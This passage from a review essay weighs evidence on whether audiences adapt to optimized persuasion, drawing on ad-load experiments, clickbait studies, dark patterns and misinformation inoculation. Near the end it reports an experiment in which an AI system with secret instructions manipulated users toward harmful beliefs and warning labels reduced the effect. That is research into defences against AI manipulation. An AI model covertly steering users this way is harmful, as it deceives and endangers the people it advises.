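Here $\alpha$ is the eventual shift in how often users click, negative if they click less (blindness) and positive if they click more (sightedness). The rate $\beta$ determines how long they take to adapt. A single value of $\beta$ gave a reasonably good fit for all ten of the changes that Google studied, but the size and direction of the shift differed between them.

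If the same rate holds in both directions, users regain their willingness to click about as fast as they lose it. That would be surprising if they had stopped seeing advertisements altogether, because they could not notice that the advertisements had improved. Partial blindness explains it better, since people who still occasionally glance at advertisements may find one useful.

The curves average over whole groups of users, so a modest change could mean that everyone clicked slightly less or that a few people stopped clicking entirely. The curves also show people adjusting to a policy that Google held fixed for about three months, whereas Premise 4 concerns an optimizer that keeps changing its policy.

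Google's researchers could use measures of the quality of earlier advertisements to predict how users would respond to changes in ad load and ranking, but they found changes to page design much harder to model. This leaves a gap in the adaptation argument, because persuasion tactics often lie in how a page presents an offer.

The effect was large enough to matter commercially. Google introduced one of its mobile ad reductions over ten weeks, extending it to another tenth of traffic each week. Users who got the reduction earlier clicked more on the remaining advertisements. Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, estimates from the published graph that clicks per advertisement rose by at most about 20%. Some of that rise was immediate, because the remaining advertisements were better on average, and the rest came from learning.

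### Putting a price on blindness

In 2011 Google changed how its auction ranks advertisements, to take account of the long-term effect of showing each one. The new ranking put more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released internal Google slides, as an exhibit in its antitrust case, that reduce the idea to a formula for the long-term value of showing an advertisement:

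$$\text{value} = \text{bid} \times \text{predicted click rate} - \text{blindness cost}$$

Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and has a 3% chance of a click, so that showing the advertisement earns 6 cents on average. Another bids $3 and has a 2.5% chance, which earns 7.5 cents. A ranking by immediate revenue prefers the higher bidder. But if that advertisement disappoints the people who click on it, and the resulting loss of future clicks costs Google 3 cents, against 1 cent for its rival, its value drops to 4.5 cents and the rival wins with 5. (These figures are invented.)

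The slides also describe Google's Melting Pot project, which sharply cut the number of advertisements by raising the minimum value they had to reach. Revenue per thousand searches fell steeply at first but recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. In a two-week test, the change would have looked like a failure, just as removing Facebook's clickbait filters would have looked like an improvement.

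Google's experience with ads is the best evidence for the claim that audience adaptation limits optimized messaging. Google measured how its users were adapting and subtracted the cost of that adaptation from the value of each ad. It found that it could do as well or better by showing fewer, better ads. The same kind of measurement led it to halve its mobile ad load.

Users did not have to become good judges of advertisements for this to work. In Khosravi and colleagues' model of the process, the chance of a click is the advertisement's own appeal multiplied by the user's current willingness to click on any advertisement. A run of bad advertisements lowers that willingness for every advertiser, good or bad. Google could see which advertisements had lowered it, and sorted the good from the bad for its users.

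Google could do so because it owned the page and expected to sell space on it for years. An advertiser with a misleading notice keeps all the clicks it wins, while most of the later loss falls on Google and other advertisers, so advertisers testing messages on their own would have had little reason to stop. Adaptation acted as a limit here because one company bore most of the loss and ran experiments long enough to detect it. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes later research by Google on an auction that uses machine learning to predict how the advertisements in one round will change a user's click rate in the next.

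The financial evidence is less clear than the evidence on clicking. According to the slides, a higher minimum also makes advertisers pay more, so higher prices may explain some of the recovered revenue. Gwern notes that if Google halved the number of mobile advertisements and nothing else changed, clicks per advertisement would have to double to keep revenue steady, and a 20% rise is far too small. Gwern infers that people must have searched perhaps 50–70% more. This estimate is probably too high. The 20% comes from a single launch, whereas the 50% cut took several. The advertisements that Google dropped presumably earned the least, and prices per click may have risen. Google's researchers also found no statistically significant learning effect on the number of users or the number of tasks per user.

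### More advertisements of the same quality

In an experiment at LinkedIn, Yan and colleagues tested what people learn when the quantity of advertisements changes but their quality does not. They varied the spacing between advertisements in the mobile feed, where the usual minimum gap was six. For example, they compared members who always had a gap of three with members who had that gap in only 0.42% of cases. This is the same design as Google's cookie-day comparison, but with member accounts instead of cookies.

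LinkedIn members with a gap of nine became more willing to click over time, while those shown more advertisements became less willing. Changing only the number of advertisements can therefore produce either blindness or sightedness. Despite this adaptation, showing more advertisements still raised both short-term and long-term revenue in most cases, at least within three months.

People who used LinkedIn daily reacted strongly at once and then stayed roughly level. Those who had not visited in the previous month started with a much smaller reaction and slowly caught up, as one would expect if learning depends on how many advertisements a person has seen rather than how many days have passed. An average taken early in a test can therefore be misleading, because it mixes people who have finished learning with people who have barely begun. Total activity in the feed did not change measurably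 in the long term, but the number of people taking part did, probably because of the less active members.

Listeners cannot look away from an audio advertisement. On the internet radio service Pandora, they have to sit through it, turn the music off or pay for a subscription without advertisements. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million Pandora listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Pandora assigned listeners to different numbers of breaks per hour and advertisements per break, and kept each listener's assignment the same throughout. Those who heard more advertisements listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to still be listening by the final month. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

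The drop in listening was modest even after 21 months. In an earlier version of the study, which Gwern quotes, each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days people tuned in. Listeners who heard about 5.0 advertisements an hour, instead of the usual 3.6, listened 2.8% less, but Pandora could still play them roughly a third more advertisements in total. The higher loads also led more people to buy ad-free subscriptions.

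A small site can lose much more traffic to avoidance. Gwern switched the banner advertisements on a personal website on and off in random two-day blocks from January to October 2017, and estimated that they reduced total traffic by 9.7%. Many visitors used ad blockers, and Gwern estimated that the loss would have been 14% if everyone had seen the banners. The advertisements earned about $30 a month, and Gwern removed them. Because the test measured total traffic, it could count readers who never arrived because nobody had recommended the site to them. It could not isolate slow learning of the kind Google found, because a regular reader's accumulated annoyance would affect both the days with banners and the days without them.

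### When people miss the advertisements

These experiments suggest that advertising is a nuisance people tolerate up to a point, but an experiment on another widely used American search engine found the opposite. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024) describes the experiment, in which Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang studied nearly 3 million users in 2017. For two months, half of the users saw the usual advertisements among the main results. For the other half, the search engine raised the quality score an advertisement needed to appear there, which moved 17% of those advertisements to the side of the page.

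The users who saw fewer prominent advertisements used the search engine less. The drop took time to appear and then lasted, which suggests that people had learned something about how useful the search engine was. It was largest among people who rarely used the engine and people who also used other engines, who could most easily search elsewhere. Sahni and Zhang found that some advertisements led to new websites missing from the ordinary results, which is a likely reason for the drop. Search engines rank sites partly by how many other sites link to them, so a good new site can take a long time to appear in the ordinary results. Its owner can buy an advertisement immediately, and has more reason to do so if visitors tend to become customers.

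The advertisements that moved aside were the lowest-scoring of those in the main positions, and people evidently still valued them. Sahni does not conclude that all search advertisements are good, and the result comes from a modest change to one search engine's threshold. But it fits Google's finding of sightedness better than it fits the theory that people simply tire of advertising. If audiences learn whether a kind of message has been worth their attention, that learning poses little threat to an optimizer whose messages are useful.

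## Clickbait and sales pressure: recognition without resistance

People can learn to skip the right-hand side of a search page because the advertisements stay there. Headlines, and the number of rooms left shown beside a hotel's price, are harder to skip because they appear among the things people came to read. To resist them, people have to recognize the tactic and discount the message. Headlines that withhold information and notices that hurry buyers therefore test premise 2, that recognition lowers a tactic's effect. Recognizing these tactics lowers people's opinion of whoever uses them, but it seems to have much less effect on what people click and buy.

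### What counts as clickbait

A clickbait headline withholds information that readers need to decide whether to click. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes how Upworthy, a website that promoted stories about social issues, had an early success by renaming a video. The founders replaced "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. Readers could tell from the first title that they would be watching someone speak, but with the second they had to click to find out what the video showed.

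A headline can be emotional or witty without being clickbait. The New York Post's 1983 headline "Headless Body in Topless Bar" is lurid and memorable, but it gives readers the main facts. Clickbait can also be honest. Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, quotes the headline "He loves Beatles, menthol cigs..and longs for muscles like Van Damme". Readers had to click to learn that "he" was North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un.

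Withholding information is supposed to work by opening a curiosity gap. People want a particular piece of information when they notice that they lack it, but only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one set of laboratory studies, people were most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they were about 50% confident that they knew it.

Many researchers use looser definitions, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (2021), Molina, Sundar and colleagues ran four automatic clickbait detectors on the same headlines and found that all four agreed only 47% of the time. Some detectors' developers had asked people to label headlines one by one, while others had counted everything from certain publishers as clickbait. In other research, "clickbait" mainly means emotional and partisan headlines. But clickbait need not be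 emotional. *You Won't Believe This!*, New Neuromarketing's summary of a study of clickbait and sharing, reports that clickbait headlines left out much more information than others but were not strongly associated with greater emotional appeal.

### Who still clicks

*The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (Serra-Garcia, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when writers optimize for clicks. In it, 149 freelancers wrote 595 short summaries of research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Some could earn a $5 bonus if a reader then answered questions about the research correctly, while others could earn it if a reader chose to read more.

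The writers whose bonus depended on further reading included a smaller amount of accurate information in their summaries, but made no more errors. Their summaries drew clicks from 24% of readers, compared with 20% for the writers paid to inform. Most readers never clicked, and among readers who saw only the summaries, knowledge of the research was 6 to 7 percentage points lower for those who got the click-seeking versions. Serra-Garcia also had the language model GPT-3.5 write summaries with the same aims, with similar results.

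These readers had probably seen a lot of clickbait, but withholding information still worked on them. The gain was modest, and withholding may not explain all of it, because the click-seeking summaries were also shorter and easier to read.

Experiments on headlines alone give a more confused picture. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier comparisons of curiosity headlines with plain ones. Curiosity headlines did significantly worse in three, significantly better in two, and neither clearly better nor worse in four. In one of the larger studies, which Joshua Scacco and Ashley Muddiman ran for the Center for Media Engagement in 2016, 2,057 American adults rated headlines such as these:

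| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Traditional | American Economy About to Boom Again |
| Forward reference | Why the American Economy is About to Boom Again |
| Question | Is the American Economy About to Boom Again? |

Headlines with forward references did no better or worse than traditional headlines. Question headlines lowered people's stated willingness to read, share or discuss the article, but only by 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

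Molina and colleagues tested whether clickbait makes people more curious. In one study, they compared headlines that machine-learning models had classified as clickbait with those classified as ordinary. In another, they kept the news story the same and gave its headline one typical feature of clickbait, such as a question, a list or a word like "this". Clickbait made people no more curious in either study. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias also report a negative effect on reading among 150 participants in this research.

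One possible explanation is that audiences have adapted, so a form that once aroused curiosity no longer does. But the researchers' clickbait may also have been weaker than what publishers write. Upworthy usually tried four or five combinations of headline and image for each article, and could keep the one that performed best. A researcher who adds "this" to a headline has copied the form of clickbait without the testing that made it effective. Molina and colleagues note that earlier experiments tended to favour plain headlines, while studies that used automatic detectors on real headlines tended to favour clickbait. The detectors could explain that difference, but so could publishers writing better clickbait than researchers do.

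### Sharing is different

The best evidence that recognizing clickbait makes it less effective comes from research on sharing. In *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022) used the persuasion knowledge model to predict that some readers would see clickbait as manipulation, think less of the publisher and become less willing to share its articles. They tested this in an experiment and then on 19,386 articles from 27 leading online publishers, matched to Twitter sharing data.

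According to New Neuromarketing's summary, the researchers found that leaving out information made people more likely to share a headline, as the curiosity gap would suggest. But people also strongly associated clickbait with an intent to manipulate, which lowered their regard for the publisher and made them significantly less likely to share. The second effect was evidently stronger in the Twitter data, where clickbait articles got far fewer shares on average.

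Publishers do not choose clickbait at random. An editor may save it for a dull story that few people would have shared under any headline. Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted for this selection, topic, and sentiment, and the reduction in sharing remained large. These adjustments depend on assumptions that a randomized experiment does not require, but their experiment also linked suspicion to less sharing.

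Someone who recognizes clickbait has more reason to hold back from sharing it than from clicking on it, because a click can be private and takes only a few seconds, while sharing puts the person's name beside the headline in front of friends or colleagues. Many people share articles without opening them. Molina and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter in which nobody had clicked on nearly 60% of shared links. In those cases, the headline was probably most of what the sharer had to judge.

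Wasike's study of 858 American social media users fits this distinction. Participants sorted ten headlines into clickbait and ordinary ones and rated how likely they were to click on each, read the story and share it. Those who sorted more accurately said they would engage less, with a correlation of −0.29. This directly supports premise 2, but sorting accuracy explains only about 8% of the variation in engagement, and the engagement was hypothetical.

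Wasike then gave some participants a short written tutorial on spotting clickbait. The others read one about the opening sentences of news stories.

| Average score | Clickbait tutorial, before → after | Other tutorial, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines sorted correctly, out of 10 | 5.64 → 5.90 | 5.68 → 5.84 |
| Stated engagement, from 1 to 5 | 2.99 → 2.85 | 2.83 → 2.79 |

The clickbait tutorial lowered engagement slightly more than the other tutorial. When Wasike looked at the three kinds of engagement separately, the difference was significant for reading and sharing but not for clicking. The clickbait tutorial helped people spot the clickbait among the headlines, but it did not significantly improve their sorting overall. Even after the training, neither group did much better than the five out of ten expected from guessing.

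People can also think less of a source and still use it. In their experiment, Scacco and Muddiman showed headlines beside the logo of either the newspaper USA Today or BuzzFeed, a site known for playful headlines. People rated the headlines 0.14 points out of five lower with the BuzzFeed logo than with the USA Today logo, and they expected worse articles. But they also said they were more willing to engage, by 0.13 points. This second result is fragile because it reversed under a different statistical model.

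The harm to a publisher's reputation may not spread to the press in general. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, randomly assigned people to read clickbait or traditional headlines. They ran the experiment once with people recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at clickbait enthusiasts and once with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Clickbait had no effect on how much people trusted the media, how much information they retained or how hostile they were to the other political side. However, the study used emotional, partisan headlines, so its null result is weak evidence about headlines that withhold information. A single session may also be too short to change anyone's trust in the media.

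### Why Upworthy declined

Upworthy reached about 50 million people a month at its peak in 2014. Doctorow included its headlines among the persuasion techniques that had lost their influence. But Upworthy's stories spread mainly through social media, and Facebook changed its ranking to show people fewer curiosity headlines. Upworthy would have lost visitors after that even if every reader had remained as curious as before, so its decline does not show that readers saw through the headlines.

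Two numbers would help to separate these explanations:

$$\text{visits} = \text{times people saw a headline} \times \text{share of viewings that led to a click}$$

Facebook's change would mainly reduce the first number, while readers' fatigue would reduce the second. Falling traffic alone is consistent with either. The explanations also overlap, because Facebook may have changed its ranking partly in response to its users' dissatisfaction. In Facebook's own long experiment, people eventually used the platform less when it stopped filtering out clickbait. If that dissatisfaction led to the change, the audience limited clickbait through the platform rather than by resisting the headlines.

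Upworthy's tests avoid part of this problem. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy ran more than 27,000 of them on its website, showing randomly chosen visitors different headlines and images for the same article. Facebook could affect who arrived at the site but not which version they saw. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used these tests to find out how much information a headline should withhold.

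They gave each headline a score from 0 to 5 for concreteness, based on ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. They then compared headlines that had appeared with the same image in the same test, which left 8,977 sets. Let $m$ be the average concreteness of the headlines in a set. In their model, the effect of making one headline more concrete by one (standardized) unit, measured in log-odds of a click, was

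$$0.168 - 0.058\,m .$$

The effect is zero when $m$ is about 2.9. Below that, a more concrete headline gets more clicks, and above it a vaguer one does. The more concrete headline had a statistically significant advantage in 8.7% of the sets, and the vaguer one in 50.9%. The differences were small even at the extremes. Among the vaguest sets, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86% for a relatively vague one. Among the most concrete sets, the corresponding rates are 1.06% and 1.17%.

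Withholding more information would therefore still have helped in about half of Upworthy's tests, at a time when the site was famous for withholding it. The visitors had already come to Upworthy, so they may have liked its style more than most people did. The failure of the vaguest headlines also doesn't show that readers had recognized a tactic, because a headline that reveals almost nothing gives readers nothing in particular to be curious about and would fail even with people who had never seen clickbait.

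The analysis pools more than two years of tests, so it cannot show whether vague headlines became less effective over that time. Nobody appears to have published click rates for a single type of headline over many years. The claim that readers have tired of clickbait therefore rests mainly on the decline of sites like Upworthy, and that decline has at least one other good explanation.

### Rooms left and other people looking

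More people recognize the tactics on hotel booking sites. After the interview with Chris, his interviewer's consultancy, Trinity McQueen, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,102 British adults in February 2019. Respondents imagined looking for a room for the following week and saw nine real claims from an unnamed booking site, according to Behavioral Scientist. Some claims used scarcity ("Only two rooms left!") and others used social proof ("16 other people viewed this room").

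| Reaction | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Read the claims as sales pressure | 65% |
| Said they were likely to distrust the company | 49% |
| Chose negative emotions such as contempt or disgust | 34% |
| Believed the claims | 16% |

The consultancy had expected this cynicism only in a subgroup, perhaps people who often book hotels. It concluded that overuse had weakened the claims and that for some people they backfired. But it had not measured bookings. Like Chris, the respondents were observers with no trip to arrange, and a survey about nine such claims gave them good reason to think about the motives behind the claims. One respondent, who sounded more resigned than resistant, had seen many websites do the same, "so don't really feel differently when I do see it."

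Even a traveller who thinks a notice is probably false can have a reason to act on it. Suppose she gives it a one in four chance of being true, and losing the room would cost her £40. Waiting then has an expected cost of £10, so she books now if she can cancel for free, because booking costs her almost nothing. A traveller who fully believed the notice would do the same, so an A/B test that counts bookings would not detect her doubt. If cancelling cost £20, more than the expected cost of waiting, she would wait, while the traveller who believed the notice would still book.

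NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!* describes a field experiment in which Anindya Ghose and colleagues tracked customers' purchases. Working with one of Asia's largest fashion retailers, they randomly assigned messages to nearly 6,000 customers who opened a particular product page. Some messages pressured customers, for example by showing how few items were left. Others helped customers feel sure of their choice, such as by pointing them to the right size.

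The pressure messages led to slightly higher sales but many more returns, so net sales were about the same for both kinds of message. A retailer that chose its messages by first-day sales would pick pressure and gain nothing after returns.

The returns might be delayed resistance from customers who felt pushed and changed their minds at home. They might also come from customers who hurried and chose the wrong size, without suspecting the message. The experiment doesn't show which, because it recorded purchases and returns but not what customers thought of the messages. In either case, the pressure worked at the moment of purchase, and many customers later returned what they had bought, which they couldn't have done with a non-refundable room.

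Research on manipulative interface design, often called "dark patterns", shows that people can dislike a tactic and still give in to it. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a data protection plan and led them to believe they would have to pay for it. With a plain choice between accepting and declining, about 11% accepted. A mildly manipulative design raised this to about 26%. An aggressive one, which made people work through several more screens to decline, raised it to about 42%, even though it also made people noticeably angrier.

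Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) asked 406 people about such designs. Most knew the designs could influence them, but that awareness did not enable them to resist. The paper's title, *"I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it. It's Ridiculous!"*, quotes a participant. These are self-reports, and people may misjudge how easily they give in.

The two studies suggest that premise 2 has a limit even when people recognize a tactic well. A false count of rooms works by creating a false belief, so it loses most of its effect on a person who sees through it. But a form that takes five screens to refuse works by making refusal tedious, and refusing is just as tedious for someone who knows why the screens are there. If audiences become good at spotting deception, an optimizer that tests widely may move towards tactics that work even when people recognize them.

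### Familiar claims and forgotten doubts

Even when recognition changes what people do at the time, its effect on what they believe can wear off. One reason is that repetition makes a claim seem truer. A claim that people have met before is easier to take in, and they tend to mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised the perceived truth of a statement by 0.37 standard deviations. Repetition has this effect even when people know the relevant facts or have money at stake for being accurate.

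In *You won't believe it!*, Béna, Rouard and Corneille (2023) tested whether this happens with clickbait, which people distrust. They wrote some statements as ordinary headlines and others as clickbait, including one about information that the Pope supposedly did not want to leak. A separate group rated the clickbait far less trustworthy, at 2.73 on a seven-point scale against 4.89. In the first experiment, 241 people read 20 of these headlines and rated how interesting they were. The participants then judged 40 plain statements of fact as true or false. Half of these restated the headlines.

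| How people had met the statement before | Share judged true |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 52% |
| As clickbait | 58% |
| As an ordinary headline | 73% |

The clickbait style cut the benefit of repetition from 21 percentage points to 6, as premise 2 predicts. But a claim people had already seen in a form they distrusted still did better than one they had never seen.

The first experiment leaves open the possibility that people forgot where they had read the claims. In the second, 291 people were therefore shown every statement as clickbait both times, at most a few minutes apart. If they had been correcting for an untrustworthy source, repetition should not have made the statements seem truer, but it did slightly. Repeated statements scored 42.65 out of 100 for truth, and new ones 40.08. Béna and colleagues conclude that people find clickbait implausible from the start, but that repetition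 still makes them believe it slightly more.

Repetition can help a slogan or a rumour because the claim stays the same each time. It should do little for a count of remaining rooms, because each count a traveller sees is for a different hotel and night. Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably help headlines phrased as questions.

Audiences could in principle learn to treat familiarity as a warning. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect of repetition reversed once people had learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood. In an experiment by Corneille and colleagues, people were more likely to think that repeated statements had circulated as fake news on social media. Béna and colleagues caution that the instructions make this result hard to interpret, and experiments with imitation social media posts have found the usual effect. If people learn such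 an association from years of online rumours, it has not been strong enough to remove the effect of repetition on clickbait.

Doubt can also fade because people remember a message but lose track of the reason to distrust it, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and colleagues first noticed it among American soldiers in the Second World War, when an army propaganda film had a larger effect on the soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. They suspected that the soldiers had forgotten who made the film. Later experiments showed that people could often still name an untrustworthy source when asked, but had stopped connecting it with the message.

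*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the experiments on this question. Over time, a message's effect grew by an average of 0.08 standard deviations when it came with a reason to doubt it, and shrank by about 0.21 when it came with a reason to trust it. The gap between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed mostly because the trusted ones became less persuasive. Even at first, people who had a reason to distrust a message were somewhat more persuaded than people who had never received it, so reasons for doubt did not usually turn people against the message.

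Warnings about false news may similarly lose their effect. As its subtitle indicates, *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that such warnings help briefly before people's political bias returns.

In 17 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, the sleeper effect appeared mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message, probably because people hold on longer to whatever they learn first. This casts some doubt on the finding that labels on sponsored content lower opinions of a brand most when they appear at the end, because that is also where their effect is most likely to fade. It also gives some support to the adaptation argument. A reader who has learned to recognize clickbait on sight has her doubts before she reads the story, and those doubts should last longer than a correction that comes afterwards.

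### Opinions and actions

Premise 2 holds reasonably well for stated attitudes. People who suspect manipulation think less of the publisher or booking site and believe its claims less. Whether the premise holds for behaviour depends on how much effort or risk the action involves and whether the person can put it off. Recognition matters most for sharing an article, which puts a person's reputation at stake, and least for a click that takes a second or a booking that feels safer to make now.

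That pattern comes from comparing separate studies, since few researchers have recorded both suspicion and real behaviour in the same people. If it holds, it weakens the argument that optimized persuasion limits itself. Most optimizers use clicks and immediate sales because they are the easiest responses to measure, and recognizing a tactic changes these responses least. A company that also counted returns and lost goodwill would have more reason to drop these tactics.

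## Discernment, general distrust and the need for feedback

To test premise 3, that bad messages lose more than good ones, researchers need to measure how often the same person accepts good messages and how often they accept bad ones. The experiments that measure both suggest that people easily become more distrustful of everything. Learning to tell good messages from bad ones is harder and seems to depend on finding out afterwards which were good.

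### Two ways to accept fewer bad messages

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the analysis of radar, separates a person's discernment from their willingness to accept. Suppose each message leaves an impression of how credible it is. Good messages leave a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person accepts any message whose impression passes some threshold. Discernment, written $d'$, is the distance between the average good impression and the average bad one, measured in standard deviations:

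$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of good messages the person accepts and $F$ is the share of bad ones. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Raising the threshold lowers both $H$ and $F$ but does not change $d'$.

Take someone who checks answers to questions, some correct and some wrong.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ |
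|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| After growing wary | 68% | 29% | 0.47 | −0.55 | 1.0 |
| After learning to judge | 90% | 30% | 1.28 | −0.52 | 1.8 |

The wary judge and the skilled judge accept almost the same share of wrong answers, but only the skilled judge has learned to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. The wary judge has raised the threshold for accepting any answer and now rejects nearly a third of the correct ones.

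On a simple count, whether premise 3 holds depends on how wary the judge was to begin with. It seems to hold even for the wary judge, whose acceptance fell by 31 points for wrong answers and 22 for correct ones. But if the same person grew warier still and accepted only 20% of correct answers, they would accept about 3% of wrong ones. Acceptance would then have fallen by another 48 points for correct answers and 26 for wrong ones. The Southampton psychologist Philip Higham and his co-authors warn that comparing average ratings of true and false content can mislead researchers in this way, and they recommend measures from signal detection instead.

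General distrust is sometimes justified. If only one answer in ten is correct, the first judge is right 45% of the time and the wary judge 71%. If nine in ten are correct, the first judge is right 85% of the time and the wary judge only 68%. So a reader whose feed fills up with rubbish has good reason to raise the threshold, but doing so harms those who still send good messages and the reader who misses them.

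Wrongly doubting true information may be common. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes work by Bertram Gawronski, Lea Nahon and Nyx Ng, who found that people are quite good at telling true information from false. When partisan bias misled people, it more often made them doubt something true than believe something false.

### How one deception hurts honest sellers

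*The Defensive Consumer* (Darke and Ritchie, 2007) directly tests how widely people generalize from a bad experience with advertising. It starts from complaints to a Canadian regulator. One advertisement for discounted computer printers failed to mention that they were refurbished, and a car dealer described a base model as "well equipped". In a series of studies, Darke and Ritchie deceived people with one advertisement and then measured their attitudes to other advertisements.

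After being deceived by an advertisement, people became more negative about later advertisements from the same company, as one would expect if they had learned something about that company. They also became more negative about advertisements from other companies, even those with different kinds of product, regions and types of claim. Even advertisers with superior products suffered. Darke and Ritchie attribute this to a negative stereotype of advertising as a whole, which the deception brought to mind. Ray (2007) reports in *Suspicious minds* that the effect was still present for advertisements people saw 24 hours later.

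In related experiments, *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) found that people disappointed by a product that had not lived up to its claims also came to trust unrelated companies less.

These results count against premise 3. The participants got clear feedback that one advertisement was deceptive, but it didn't help them tell which other advertisements were honest. A day is also much shorter than the months over which audiences usually adapt. Someone who later encounters many honest advertisers might regain trust, just as good advertisements restored Google users' willingness to click.

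### Training against manipulation

People might judge better if someone taught them what to look for. Psychological inoculation tries to do this. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to weakened examples of misleading techniques, and it explains how they work. The best-known version is Bad News, a browser game by Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), described in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*. The player acts as a fake news producer and learns six techniques: polarizing an audience, stirring up emotion, spreading conspiracy theories, trolling, deflecting blame and impersonating others.

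An early experiment by Basol and colleagues seemed to show that the game works. Participants rated a set of tweets, played either Bad News or Tetris, and rated the tweets again. Bad News players lowered their ratings of the false tweets more than Tetris players did. But the set contained 18 false tweets and only three true ones, so a player who had come to doubt everything would have given much the same ratings as one who had learned to spot manipulation.

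Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 353 Canadian students in four separately run versions, using 24 false tweets and eight true ones. Belief in the false tweets fell in all four versions, as before. Across all four, players' belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones.

Graham and colleagues measured discernment by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true tweet as truer than a randomly chosen false one. Pure guessing gives 0.5. The game had no detectable effect on discernment, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by about eight to one. In one of the four versions, ratings dropped slightly more for false tweets than for true ones, but the result was barely significant and did not hold when the researchers combined all four.

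The same pattern appears in older experiments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed them in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* and found that players mostly became more inclined to call any item false.

Defenders of inoculation replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped to create the game Bad News. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the new analysis a direct rebuttal of the earlier and much smaller one.

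However, another pooled analysis of similar size reached the opposite conclusion. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no more discerning. Paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them stricter. This suggests that participants had some ability they were not bothering to use, much as busy customers fail to use what they know about salespeople.

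The two analyses cover different mixes of training, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a recent review, considers the question unsettled. Both sides agree that trained people believe fewer false items. If training also greatly improved discernment, that result would probably depend less on who ran the analysis.

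One plausible reason for the small gain is that Bad News teaches players to suspect posts that stir up emotion or divide people, even though true news often does both. A player who applies the lesson faithfully will reject some true stories too.

There is little evidence on how long the training's effects last. In the preprint's pooled data, gains in discernment appeared three to four weeks after the training, but by then people had also become stricter. The preprint recommends longer follow-ups. Gains that appear only weeks later are odd if the effects simply wear off, and the late measurements may come from different experiments than the early ones.

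### Warnings during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help people while they are being manipulated. In the trial, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI system with secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the other half, labels appeared after the system's third reply, naming the kind of pressure in each manipulative reply. Participants could click a label to see the phrase containing that pressure and the hidden goal it might serve.

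Participants rated how true the belief was on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the system's goal without labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. They could resist the system without arguing with it. About 40% of their messages offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the system's motives.

This is strong evidence that explaining a tactic as it happens can protect people, as premise 2 predicts. It offers little evidence about premise 3, because every participant talked to a manipulative system. The labelled group might have resisted good advice from an honest system just as firmly.

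There was also some sign that distrust spread. After the researchers told everyone at the end what the system had been doing, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, much as Darke and Ritchie's participants came to distrust advertisers who had done nothing wrong. Belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell more in the labelled group.

The labels were also better than any that users are likely to get outside a laboratory, because they came from the system's record of which tactic it had planned to use. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them.

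### When people find out whether a message was good

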